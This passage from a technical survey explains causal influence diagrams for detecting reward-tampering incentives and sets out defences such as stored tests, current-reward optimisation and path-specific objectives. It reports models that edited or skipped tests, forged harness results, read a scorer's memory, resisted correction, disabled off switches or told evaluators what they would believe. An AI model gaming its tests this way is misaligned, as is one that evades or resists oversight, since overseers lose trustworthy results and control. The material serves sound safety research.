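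The arrow from $A_1$ to $\Theta_2$ represents both legitimate and illegitimate influence, since visiting the user and stepping on a number tile both change the reward function. To distinguish the two kinds of influence, the designers have to write a separate list of permitted combinations of state and action. A failed test therefore identifies a part of the channel that the agent may have reason to influence, but the designers still have to work out whether that influence would be tampering.

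### A node for the reward function's inputs

An agent can leave the reward function alone and falsify what it sees. To represent this, Everitt and colleagues add a node for the observation $O_t$ and a node $\Theta^O_t$ for the way the observation depends on the facts that matter to the task:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\, \Theta^O_t)$$

The reward depends on observations and not directly on the state. For simplicity, the agent and the reward function share the same observation.

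In this version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four cells above and to the right of it, and the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest observation of the goal area. Visiting one special tile adds a fake diamond to one of the four visible cells, and visiting another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent as it moves, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four cells with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

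The corresponding path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$$

so a standard agent may also have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. Another path, from $O_2$ through the next action to the next reward, represents the protection that comes from sharing observations. The diagram would lack this path if the reward function had its own camera.

Everitt and colleagues define $\Theta^O_t$ as the relation between the observation and task-relevant facts, such as where the diamonds are. Roughly, it describes how the observation would respond if somebody moved a diamond beforehand. With a photograph in front of the camera, the observation would no longer respond, so this tampering changes $\Theta^O_t$. They don't use the relation between the observation and the complete state of the world because the photograph would not change it: the camera would still show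 whatever is in front of it.

This relation is also harder to check than a reward function. Engineers can run a reward program on any input, but the input to $\Theta^O_t$ is a state of the world, which they can't set arbitrarily. The agent in a real system may be able to attack both the reward function and its inputs, so a complete diagram needs both kinds of node.

### Which arrows to draw

An engineer who is unsure about an arrow should include it, because an unnecessary arrow can make a safe design fail the test, but a missing one can let an unsafe design pass. For example, Everitt and colleagues point out that if others can read the agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. An engineer who assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions would leave out any arrow from $\Theta_t$ to later states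 and miss this incentive. The omission doesn't change the result for a standard agent, whose diagram fails anyway, but it could hide a remaining incentive to tamper in a redesign that cuts only the arrows from the reward function to the reward.

How a diagram divides the reward process into nodes can also hide an incentive. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable has little practical meaning if another variable acts as a proxy for it. For example, a reward program might keep two copies of a setting that always change together. Showing that the agent has no incentive to alter one copy provides little assurance if it has an incentive to alter the other.

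Matching the probabilities is not enough to make an arrow correct. Suppose a decision $D$ is 0 or 1, a register $X$ copies the decision, and the reward program pays the number in the register. The correct diagram is

$$D \to X \to U$$

with the functions $X = D$ and $U = X$. Someone who saw only records of past runs could instead draw one arrow from $D$ to $X$ and another from $D$ to $U$, with the functions $X = D$ and $U = D$. All three variables are equal in every run under both models, whatever policy the agent follows.

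The two models nevertheless differ on whether there is an incentive. The optimal decision is 1, which earns a reward of 1. If the decision stayed at 1 but the register took the value it has under decision 0, the reward in the correct model would fall to 0, so there is an ICI. In the other model the reward would stay at 1 because it does not depend on the register, so there is no ICI. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use a pair of diagrams that differ in this way to show why every arrow must be causal.

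Reversing an arrow causes a similar problem. In the other example, one variable is random and a second depends on it. Reversing the arrow between them leaves every probability the same, but only the correct diagram shows that the agent may have a reason to respond to the first variable or may benefit from controlling it.

To find the error, the engineer has to read the reward program, or change the register by hand while keeping the agent's decision fixed and see whether the reward changes. More records of the same kind would not reveal the error, even if they covered every possible policy.

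### Several decisions

The path theorem applies to diagrams with a single decision, but the gridworld diagrams have two. The engineer can fix the policy for every action except the one being examined. The others then become chance nodes, and the theorem applies to the decision that remains. Alternatively, the engineer can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision.

Everitt and colleagues describe drawbacks to both methods in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. Combining all the actions into one decision works only with a single agent, and it no longer shows which action an incentive belongs to. Fixing the other policies is questionable because the definition of an incentive involves a hypothetical change to the environment, and an agent that learned of the change might adapt its later behaviour. They suggest using the single-decision criterion only when nothing else in the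 system would adapt to that change.

Carey defines incentives for several decisions by fixing the other decisions in every relevant way and comparing the results. In one example, an agent enters the two digits of a combination lock, one at a time. The combination is 9, 9, and the reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 if not. If the first digit entered was 9, entering 9 again opens the lock, but the reward would have been 0 if the second dial had been set to 3, so there is an ICI on the second dial. If the first digit was 8, the lock stays shut whatever the second dial shows, so there is no ICI.

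The definition therefore distinguishes an incentive present under every optimal policy from one present under at least one optimal policy. It makes the same distinction for all policies, including bad ones. The second dial has an incentive under every optimal policy, since each enters 9 first, but not under every policy. Carey and colleagues also cover multi-decision incentives in the 2025 version of their paper.

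A coding agent may need write permission before it can edit a test file. While it lacks permission, its next action cannot affect the file, so it has no incentive to tamper at that step. Once it has permission, it may have one. An engineer who examined only the agent's current policy could miss this incentive, so a certificate should rule it out under every policy for the other decisions.

The path test can do this. Fixing the other decisions turns them into chance nodes but leaves the arrows unchanged. If no path runs from an action through the channel to the reward, the proof for a single decision applies to that action however the others are fixed. The converse, that no better test based on the diagram exists, remains unproved. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) contains the first proof of this kind for several decisions, but it concerns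 which information is useful to an agent and leaves instrumental control incentives to future work.

Some agents change objective between steps. In the gridworld, an agent might always plan with the reward function currently in force, gather rocks at first, and start removing them after a correction. Everitt and colleagues draw the later self of such an agent as a separate agent with its own decision and utility nodes. The earlier self may then have a reason to influence the reward function because of what its successor will do, along the path

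$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

where $R_3$ is the final reward as the earlier self would calculate it. A standard agent does not need this treatment, because it maximises the same sum of observed rewards at every step.

Where we draw the boundary of the agent can affect whether the diagram admits an ICI, even when the agent acts only once. Carey considers a system that learns to predict the reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the whole system is the agent and its utility is the actual reward, a path runs from the action through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits an ICI on the state. If the agent is only the part that selects the action and its utility is the predicted reward, the effect on the next state counts as a side effect, and there is no ICI on it. The physical system is the same in both cases, and its influence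 on the state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

The same problem arises in actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions to get high scores from a critic that learns to predict reward. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, but it does not meet the single-agent definition of an ICI. For certification, the cautious choice is to draw the system as one agent whose utility is the reward used to train it, because otherwise an engineer could obtain a certificate just by redrawing the agent's boundary.

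### Software

Once the diagram is drawn, a program can easily run the path test. It follows the arrows forwards from the decision and marks every node it reaches, then marks every node from which the arrows lead to a utility node. The nodes with both marks are the ones that admit an ICI.

PyCID, an open-source Python library, has functions for computing incentives in single-agent diagrams, according to *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). The user lists the nodes and arrows and can add the probabilities or functions behind them. The library can also draw diagrams and handle several agents. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) explains that PyCID's main class builds on existing software for Bayesian networks, because a diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network once every agent has a policy. Benthall and Lujan are developing a separate package, scikit-agent,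 for their recurring models. None of these tools can check whether the user has drawn the right arrows.

### A coding agent that can edit its tests

Many language models learn to program by reinforcement learning. The model receives a task and a set of files, edits the files and runs commands, and gets a reward if its program passes automated tests. Suppose that the tests are in the same folder as the program and the model can edit both. Treating the model's whole policy as one decision $D$, we can draw the following nodes:

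- $C$ is the program the model writes.
- $T$ is the set of tests that determine its reward.
- $H$ is the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results.
- $V$ is the recorded result.
- $R$ is the reward, which is 1 if $V$ shows that every test passed and 0 otherwise.

Arrows run from $D$ to $C$, $T$ and $H$, from each of these to $V$, and from $V$ to $R$. The intended path is $D \to C \to V \to R$. But the diagram also contains

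$$D \to T \to V \to R \qquad\qquad D \to H \to V \to R$$

so it admits an ICI on the tests and on the harness, and the design fails.

Suppose that an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 60 per cent of the time, while replacing the tests with ones that always pass succeeds every time but leaves the program unwritten. The optimal policy replaces the tests and earns 1. Setting only the tests to what they would have been after an honest attempt would reduce the reward to 0, because there would be no program to pass them. On an easy task that the model always solves, honest work would earn as much as replacing the tests, so there would be no ICI, but the diagram would still fail.

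In the gridworld's terms, the tests are part of the implemented reward function, so rewriting them is reward function tampering. Forging the record of results is input tampering, if we take the reward function to be the final rule that turns the record into a number. A model can also write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without solving the general problem. This is gaming rather than tampering, because the influence runs only along $D \to C \to V \to R$, the same path as honest work.

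Programmers often want a model to write its own tests. If one node represented all the tests, the diagram would show this useful work as possible tampering. The model's own tests should therefore have a separate node, with no arrow to the recorded result if they don't count towards the reward.

Making the test files read-only removes the arrow from $D$ to $T$, and protecting the harness's files removes the one from $D$ to $H$. However, a harness often runs the program in the same process as the tests, where the program can change how the harness behaves. This calls for an arrow from $C$ to $H$, which an engineer could easily forget, and it leaves the path

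$$D \to C \to H \to V \to R$$

AI companies have reported exploits of this kind. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned two of them during training. It made the program exit before all the tests had run, and it raised an exception that caused the harness to skip tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a model that added a configuration file to make the harness report every test as passed. The researchers had given this model documents describing such exploits, so its behaviour shows that the exploit works but not how often a model would find it unaided.

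In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR reports how often a finished model, OpenAI's o3, exploited the scoring or the task set-up. The model did so in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 per cent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 per cent) on HCAST, a broader set of mostly software tasks. These counts include exploits other than edited tests. In one case, o3 had to write fast code for a graphics processor. It searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that, and disabled a function that the timer needed to measure the run correctly.

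o3's rate of reward hacking was about forty times higher on RE-Bench tasks than on HCAST tasks. METR attributes the difference partly to o3 being able to read the whole scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, which it could not do on most HCAST tasks. In a diagram, access to the scoring code is an information link into the decision. Adding that link creates no new path from the decision through the channel to the reward, so the path test gives the same result with or without it, despite the large difference in hacking rates.

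## Redesigning the reward so that the test is passed

When a diagram fails the path test, designers can isolate the reward channel from the agent or change the objective so that it no longer depends on that channel. In the gridworld of rocks and diamonds, they could wall off the tiles that set the reward function, or calculate the agent's reward so that it ignores what the agent does to those tiles.

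Everitt and colleagues prefer to change the objective, because a capable agent may get around most barriers. If people correct the reward function after watching the agent, isolation also cannot remove the arrow from the agent's action to the channel, because the agent influences the function through those people.

Most designs that change the objective do one of two things. Some score the future with the current version of the channel, which no future action can alter. Others make the reward depend on a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence, such as what the user really wants. The agent's objective can change over time under the first approach, while the second is harder to specify and takes more computation. Both are special cases of a method that counts only an action's effects along chosen causal paths.

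### Scoring the future with the current reward function

At step $k$, a standard agent scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force when it gets there. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs able to rewrite any part of their own code, proposed in 2007 that such a program should score all future states with the function in force at the moment of decision. The objective changes from

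$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t) \qquad\text{to}\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k)$$

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. The agent may still be able to rewrite later functions, but they no longer enter the sum. The agent cannot influence $\Theta_k$, because that function was in place before the agent chose its action.

The agent's objective now changes whenever the reward function does. Agents that plan for such changes have different incentives from agents that ignore them.

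In the gridworld, the agent starts with a wall on its right and the user's tile directly below it, so the shortest way to the rocks and diamonds crosses the user's tile. A detour takes two extra steps. The initial reward function gives $1$ for each step that a rock is in the goal area and $-1$ for each step that a diamond is. If the agent crosses the user's tile, the user corrects the function to reward diamonds. Suppose the short route leaves ten steps with an object in the goal area and the detour leaves eight. An agent that plans for changes to its reward function foresees that on the short route it would be corrected and then deliver a diamond. Under its current function, it values that route at $-10$ and the detour, after which it would deliver a rock, at $8$, so it takes the detour. An agent that ignores changes assumes it will gather rocks either way. It values the short route at $10$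 and the detour at $8$, so it crosses the user's tile, receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

Under Everitt and colleagues' Claim 2, an agent that plans for changes can have only one instrumental goal for its reward function, which is to preserve it. Its diagram fails the path test, so the claim limits the agent's reasons for influencing the function but does not rule them out. Preserving the function means that every later policy that is optimal under the new function must also be optimal under the old one. The agent could therefore accept an edit that changed the numbers but not the best behaviour. It has no reason to give itself an easier reward, but it may resist correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as reward tampering.

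Claim 3 is a full certificate. An agent that ignores changes to its reward function chooses its next action as if it would control all later actions and never see a later reward function. In the diagram of that objective, no path runs from a later function to any reward, so the agent has no reason to rewrite the function or to protect it. It also has no reason to seek correction, so it would keep gathering rocks if the user stood away from the shortest route.

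An agent that plans for changes to its reward function is also harder to program. It has to predict future reward functions as well as future states, and it has to work backwards from the last step, because the best action now depends on what it will choose later. An agent that ignores changes only predicts states and scores them with its current function. But its objective is hypothetical, since it will later follow whatever function it is given, and this may limit how designers can train it. Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the designs based on whether it matters more that the agent guards the function against accidents or that the user can change it.

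### Three missing arrows

Both claims depend on assumptions about the reward function, and each assumption corresponds to arrows absent from the diagram. Let $R_t^k$ be the reward that the function from step $k$ assigns to step $t$.

- A private function has no direct effect on the world, so there are no arrows $\Theta_t \to S_{t'}$. If others can read the function, the agent may have reason to change it to win their cooperation.
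- An uninformative function gives the agent no extra evidence about how the world will behave, so there are no arrows $\Theta_* \to S_t$. If this fails, an agent that plans for changes might tamper with its function just to see how the user reacts, since the reaction could reveal something useful.
- A state-based function scores the state and takes no account of which function is in force, so there are no arrows $\Theta_t \to R_t^k$ for $k \neq t$. If this fails, a function could, for example, pay a bonus for every later step at which some other function was in force. The agent would then have reason to install that other function.

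Claim 2 requires all three assumptions. Claim 3 requires only that the reward function be private and state-based, because an agent that plans as if it will never see a later function cannot plan to learn from one. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only partly, and they expect designers to judge case by case how badly an assumption fails and what the consequences are.

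### Which learning algorithms ignore modification

Claims 2 and 3 describe objectives, but designers still have to find a learning algorithm that pursues the one they want. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies a related problem, in which a supervisor, a safety constraint or a fault sometimes replaces the action the agent's policy selected. Changing the reward function has a similar effect, because the agent's later actions will differ from those its present policy would choose. The paper examines which common algorithms learn to avoid such replacements and which behave as if they never happened.

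The answer depends on how an algorithm estimates the value of an action. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

$$R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \;\;\text{(Q-learning)} \qquad\qquad R + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \;\;\text{(Sarsa)}$$

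Here $s'$ is the next state. Q-learning uses the next action with the highest estimated value, even if a supervisor would block it, so interventions don't affect its estimates. Sarsa uses a specific next action $a'$, which can be defined in two ways when a supervisor intervenes. "Virtual Sarsa" draws $a'$ from the agent's own policy, and Langlois and Everitt prove that it converges to the same values as Q-learning. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action actually taken, so it learns to predict interventions and avoid states where they happen. Evolution strategies try out whole policies, without estimating action values, and favour those that collect the most reward. They can therefore exploit any way of avoiding intervention, including a policy that behaves well only while the supervisor is checking it.

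One experiment lets the agent choose between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, though 10 per cent of the time it ends up in the one it did not choose. It can then complete the task or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real run and the agent gets $-3$. Each algorithm was trained 100 times and learned the same policy every time.

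The table lists those policies and the expected reward that follows from the rules. Its last two columns come from two gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of its later moves random.

| Algorithm | Learned policy | Expected reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
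| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Choose reality, exploit everywhere | $-2.6$ | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Choose simulation, exploit everywhere | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Choose reality, exploit only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best choice because they exploit the flaw openly, which makes it obvious to the supervisor. The same disregard for modifications to their actions leads them to drink the whisky. Similarly, an agent that ignored changes to its reward function would not protect it from damage.

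Virtual Sarsa is an on-policy algorithm that ignores modification. This contradicts earlier researchers' guess that off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning, which learn about a policy other than the one they follow, ignore modification and that on-policy algorithms such as Sarsa do not.

The convergence proofs apply only to algorithms that store a separate value for every state and action and try every combination infinitely often. This excludes REINFORCE, the simplest of the policy-gradient algorithms, which are the usual choice for training language models. In a further test, REINFORCE behaved unlike the other algorithms, and Langlois and Everitt left its behaviour for later work. Everitt and colleagues only suggest that the results for modified actions carry over to modified reward functions. Designers therefore cannot assume that a language model trained in the usual way will ignore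 changes to its reward function.

### Learning the intended reward function

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function accepts correction but cannot prepare for it. In other designs, the agent treats the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward function, so it can plan for them without resisting them. For this to work, the agent's actions must not change the expected result of the learning process.

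In direct learning, the reward is $R(S_t;\Theta_*)$, calculated from the intended function itself. The agent cannot observe $\Theta_*$, so it starts with a probability for each possible function and revises these probabilities using data $D_t$ from the user. The intended function passes the path test because no action can influence it. The data do not pass, because of paths such as

$$A_1 \to D_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3$$

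However, every such path runs through one of the agent's later actions, so the data can affect the reward only by informing those actions. Claim 4 follows, which states that the agent's only instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended function. This claim needs the same three assumptions as Claim 2, with the user's data in place of the implemented function.

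For example, suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the user wants rocks or diamonds, and that delivering the right object earns 1 and the wrong one $-1$. If it forges a message asking for rocks, it knows the message didn't come from the user, so its probabilities stay at one half. Delivering a rock then has an expected reward of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 0$. If it asks the user, it can deliver the right object and earn 1. In the gridworld, if a direct learner knows it can trust the user's corrections, it visits the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

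The agent must know, however, that a forged message is uninformative. For this it needs a likelihood, the probability of each message given each possible intended function. The designers have to supply the likelihood, because the agent never observes $\Theta_*$ or the rewards that depend on it and so cannot learn the likelihood from experience. They might assume that users act more or less rationally to get the task done, but that assumption does not describe data that the agent has tampered with. If the likelihood is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

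A programmer can also spoil the design by having the agent infer its best guess of the intended function from the data so far and score all future states with that guess. The agent then ignores changes and has no reason to consult the user. A direct learner must take into account what it would have learned along the way in each future it considers.

Counterfactual reward functions avoid the need to specify a likelihood. The designers choose a fixed policy $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ that has little influence on the user, and the agent maximises

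$$\sum_t R(S_t;\tilde\Theta_t)$$

where $S_t$ is the state that its real behaviour produces and $\tilde\Theta_t$ is the reward function that would have existed if it had followed $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. The objective is thus itself a nested counterfactual. Nothing the agent does can change what would have happened under the safe policy. Under Claim 5, which needs the three original assumptions, its only instrumental goal for the implemented function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one.

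Suppose the safe policy in the gridworld is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that its reward function would reward diamonds if it followed this policy, so it gathers diamonds. It can learn how the user makes corrections from experience if corrections come about in the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. But it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

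Neither claim excludes harmful ways of getting information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. However, an agent unsure of its future objective may take more care to avoid side effects.

They also propose a combination in which the agent learns the intended reward function but ignores changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that returns the current reward function, and the agent has no reason to prevent this.

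### Falsified inputs

The designs so far protect the reward function but not the observations it reads.

A history-based reward function takes all the agent's past actions and observations as input, instead of only the latest one. This is enough to identify exactly which deterministic policy the agent has followed so far. Under Claim 7, if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-based function that rewards the agent only while it keeps to that policy avoids input tampering. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that walks up one cell, steps right to push the diamond into the goal area, and stops.

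Anyone able to write this function could more easily program the policy itself. A useful function would have to recognise success however the agent achieves it. Claim 7 also provides no certificate, because the path from the action through the observations to the reward remains, and only the choice of rewards removes the benefit of tampering. A history-based function also doesn't prevent reward function tampering, since an agent that has already replaced the function no longer receives its penalties.

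Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward should depend on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead may use a belief state $B_t$ that summarises its history and a model that predicts future observations from $B_t$. The reward becomes $R(B_t;\Theta)$. If the agent tapes fake diamonds to its camera, its best predictions still depend on where the real diamond is, because adding a fifth fake would clear the view. Training a model to predict observations therefore encourages it to keep track of the real diamond.

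The meaning of a belief state depends on the model. One model might express 90 per cent confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as $(0.9, 0.1)$, and another as $(0.1, 0.9)$. Swapping the models would reverse the behaviour that the reward function encourages. As with changes to the reward function, an agent can plan for changes to its model or ignore them. Under Claim 8, an agent that plans for them may have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. Under Claim 9, an agent that ignores them has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

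Claim 9 certifies the predictive model and not the camera. When Everitt and colleagues combine their designs in one diagram, the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to B_2 \to R_2$$

remains. The agent may still have a legitimate reason to influence its observations, since it has to see the goal area to become confident that the diamond is there. What it loses is the gain from deceiving itself. This requires that the observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done, and that the reward function reads the beliefs correctly.

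The table summarises the designs. The first five rows cover the gridworld where the agent can change its reward function, and the last three cover the one where it can falsify its observations.

| Design | Remaining incentive over the channel | Behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | May rewrite the function | Sets both numbers to $+1$, collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, plans for changes | Preserve the function | Avoids the user and the number tiles, gathers rocks |
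| Current function, ignores changes | None | Does not avoid the user, gathers diamonds |
| Direct learning | Make the user's data more informative | Visits the user, then gathers diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | Make the function more informative about its counterfactual version | Predicts the user's correction, gathers diamonds |
| Standard agent | May falsify observations | Fills its view with fake diamonds, walks to the goal area |
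| History-based reward | Not ruled out by the diagram | Pushes the diamond into the goal area under a suitable function |
| Belief-based reward, ignores model changes | None over the predictive model | Does the task if the function reads its beliefs correctly |

### Reading the agent's beliefs

If a belief-based reward function misreads certain belief states, the agent can earn reward by entering them. The risk is greatest when the beliefs are patterns of activity in a neural network, which people have to interpret. Ward and colleagues analyse feedback that depends on such an interpretation. They treat the network's internal activity as the agent's decision, because training shapes that activity but not how it produces behaviour. The diagram then has a path from the activity through the interpretation to the reward, so the agent may have an incentive to fool the interpreter.

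Designers could instead ask the agent what it believes and reward correct answers. This is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, meaning knowledge of facts the questioner cannot observe. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable. They compare an honest agent with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer its evaluator would believe.

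In one example, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. If every training label is right, an honest agent and an evaluation simulator earn the same reward. Their judgments differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the simulator would call correct.

The impossibility theorem generalises this example. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make one in some other situation, and the training strategy does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. The strategy may then produce an evaluation simulator. The proof compares an objective that rewards the most probable answer with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. The same policies are optimal for both objectives throughout training, so the strategy does not exclude an agent that pursues agreement.

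A second theorem shows that every optimal agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that some code has a bug and 80 per cent sure that the engineer will miss it. Its expected reward is 0.2 for reporting the bug and 0.8 for calling the code correct.

Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is right about what it directly observes, and that feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour. The second theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, so the theorem would not directly cover an agent that pushes diamonds around. The first theorem shows that an evaluation simulator is a possible result of training, but does not give a probability. It does not apply to a strategy that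 favours honest agents, perhaps by examining their internal activity.

The theorems do not cover Hibbard's proposal either, because its reward function reads the agent's beliefs without asking questions. But if designers train a component to read those beliefs, using belief states that people have labelled, the same ambiguity seems to return. Even if every label is right, the labels fit both a component that reads the agent's beliefs about diamonds and one that reads its beliefs about what people would think.

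### Grading a coding agent with stored tests

The coding agent that can edit its tests allows a much simpler repair. The designers store a copy of the tests before the episode and grade the program with that copy. Let $T_0$ be the stored tests and $T$ the test files in the model's folder. The diagram now contains

$$D \to T \qquad\qquad T_0 \to V \to R$$

The model can still edit the files in its folder, but no path leads from them to the reward. The stored copy of the tests also meets the criterion, provided that the model really can't reach it, because then no path leads from the model's decision to the copy.

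In the earlier example of a hard task, replacing the tests now earns 0 and an honest attempt still earns 0.6 on average, so the optimal policy is to write the program. This is the simplest form of current-RF optimisation. The stored tests are the reward function in force at the start of the episode, and they score the whole episode, so the agent's objective doesn't change during it.

The harness needs protection too. *Sandman* (2026), which describes a service for training coding agents, mentions an earlier agent that used a configuration file to bypass its tests. The service now restores the official tests, leaves test-configuration files out of the agent's submitted changes, and runs each set of tests in a separate container.

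*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) applies similar rules when it evaluates coding agents. The grader restores the test files from frozen copies before every run, executes the submitted program without special privileges in a disposable copy of the project, and counts a skipped or deleted test as a failure. It also fails every test if a run alters protected configuration. Unlike restoring files, this penalty makes the reward depend on whether the configuration is intact. The agent therefore still has an instrumental control incentive, but the incentive is to leave the configuration alone.

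Developers can also hide the tests, as Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) did in *FrogNano* for each newly generated task while training a small coding model. Hiding the tests removes the information link from them to the model's decision, so the model cannot tailor its program to the expected answers.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared these measures on finished models. They altered tests to contradict the task description, so that a model could pass only by cheating. When models could edit the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54 per cent of one set of tasks from real software projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent. Making the tests read-only, and restoring any that a model had modified, worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models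 also solved fewer of the original tasks.

Even with read-only tests, some programs recognised particular test inputs, and others redefined the comparison operator so that any answer counted as equal to the expected one. Both kinds of cheating affect the reward through the same path in the diagram as honest work, so the designers cannot cut that path without also removing the reward for writing a correct program.

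## Path-specific objectives

A path-specific objective (PSO) scores an action by only some of its effects. The designers choose the parts of the world that the agent should not use as a means to reward. They calculate the agent's score as if its actions had not affected those parts, although in reality they can. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the method and showed that several earlier remedies for reward tampering are versions of it.

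### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for delicate state, meaning a part of the environment that is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to harm through deliberate influence). A user's political opinions have both properties. Few people would want a company to specify which opinions its recommender system should reward, and a recommender that gained clicks by changing opinions could do a lot of damage.

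A state can be subtle for several reasons:

- It may be unethical to rank its possible values, as with political opinions.
- A ranking may exist, but the designers may not be able to describe it reliably.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward they have written.
- The law may forbid the reward. Deliberately moving a market price, for example, may count as market manipulation.
- The designers may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

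The reward channel is subtle because designers cannot enforce a penalty for tampering on an agent that is able to delete the penalty.

The method removes the agent's reason to influence the delicate state deliberately, but the agent could still harm that state by accident. The agent is therefore safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes seldom harm it.

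### Path-specific effects

The method builds on Pearl's way of measuring one variable's effect on another along chosen paths. In one of his examples, a birth-control pill may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also causes clots, and the pill prevents pregnancy, so the pill may raise the risk along one path while lowering it along another. The pill's direct effect is how much a woman's risk would change if she took it but her pregnancies were as they would have been without it. Assuming that no woman is pregnant would measure a different effect, because some women would have become pregnant without the pill.

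The general definition requires a set of arrows $g$ to keep, a default value $x^*$ for the cause, and the value $x$ whose effect is of interest. Pearl rewrites the function for each variable $i$ as

$$f_i^*(pa_i(g), u) = f_i(pa_i(g),\, pa_i^*(\bar g),\, u)$$

The inputs that arrive along kept arrows, $pa_i(g)$, take their values as usual, while those along the other arrows, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$, take the values they would have had under $x^*$. The background factors $u$ stay the same. The path-specific effect is the total effect of changing $x^*$ to $x$ in the rewritten model.

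Suppose that $V = X$, $W = V + X$ and $Y = V + W$. When $X$ changes from 0 to 1, $V$ becomes 1, $W$ becomes 2 and $Y$ rises from 0 to 3. To find the part of this effect that travels along $X \to V \to W \to Y$, we let $V$ become 1 but give $W$ the old value of $X$, so that $W = 1 + 0 = 1$. We then give $Y$ the old value of $V$, so that $Y = 0 + 1 = 1$. This path therefore carries 1 unit of the total effect of 3. We could not find this by holding $V$ or $W$ constant, since both have to change to carry the effect.

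### The objective and Proposition 1

Farquhar and colleagues divide the state of an MDP at each step into a delicate part $Z_t$ and a robust part $S_t$, which the agent may use freely. In general, the action, $Z_t$ and $S_t$ all influence $Z_{t+1}$ and $S_{t+1}$, and the reward can depend on both parts of the state.

To stop the agent from using $Z$ to get reward, the designers remove the arrows $A_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ and $S_{t'} \to Z_{t'+1}$ from the decision onwards. Removing only the arrows from the actions would not be enough, because an action could still affect the delicate state $Z$ through the robust state $S$, along $A_1 \to S_2 \to Z_3$. The arrows out of $Z$ stay. Let $G$ be the original diagram and $G'$ the reduced one.

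The PSO for an action $a$ also needs a default action $\bar a$ and a policy $\pi$ that the agent expects to follow at later steps. It is defined as

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = SE_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)$$

where $SE_{G'}$ is Pearl's path-specific effect on the total reward $\mathcal{U}$ and $\varepsilon$ stands for the background factors. Fixing the policy for later steps leaves only one decision, so the path theorem for single decisions applies.

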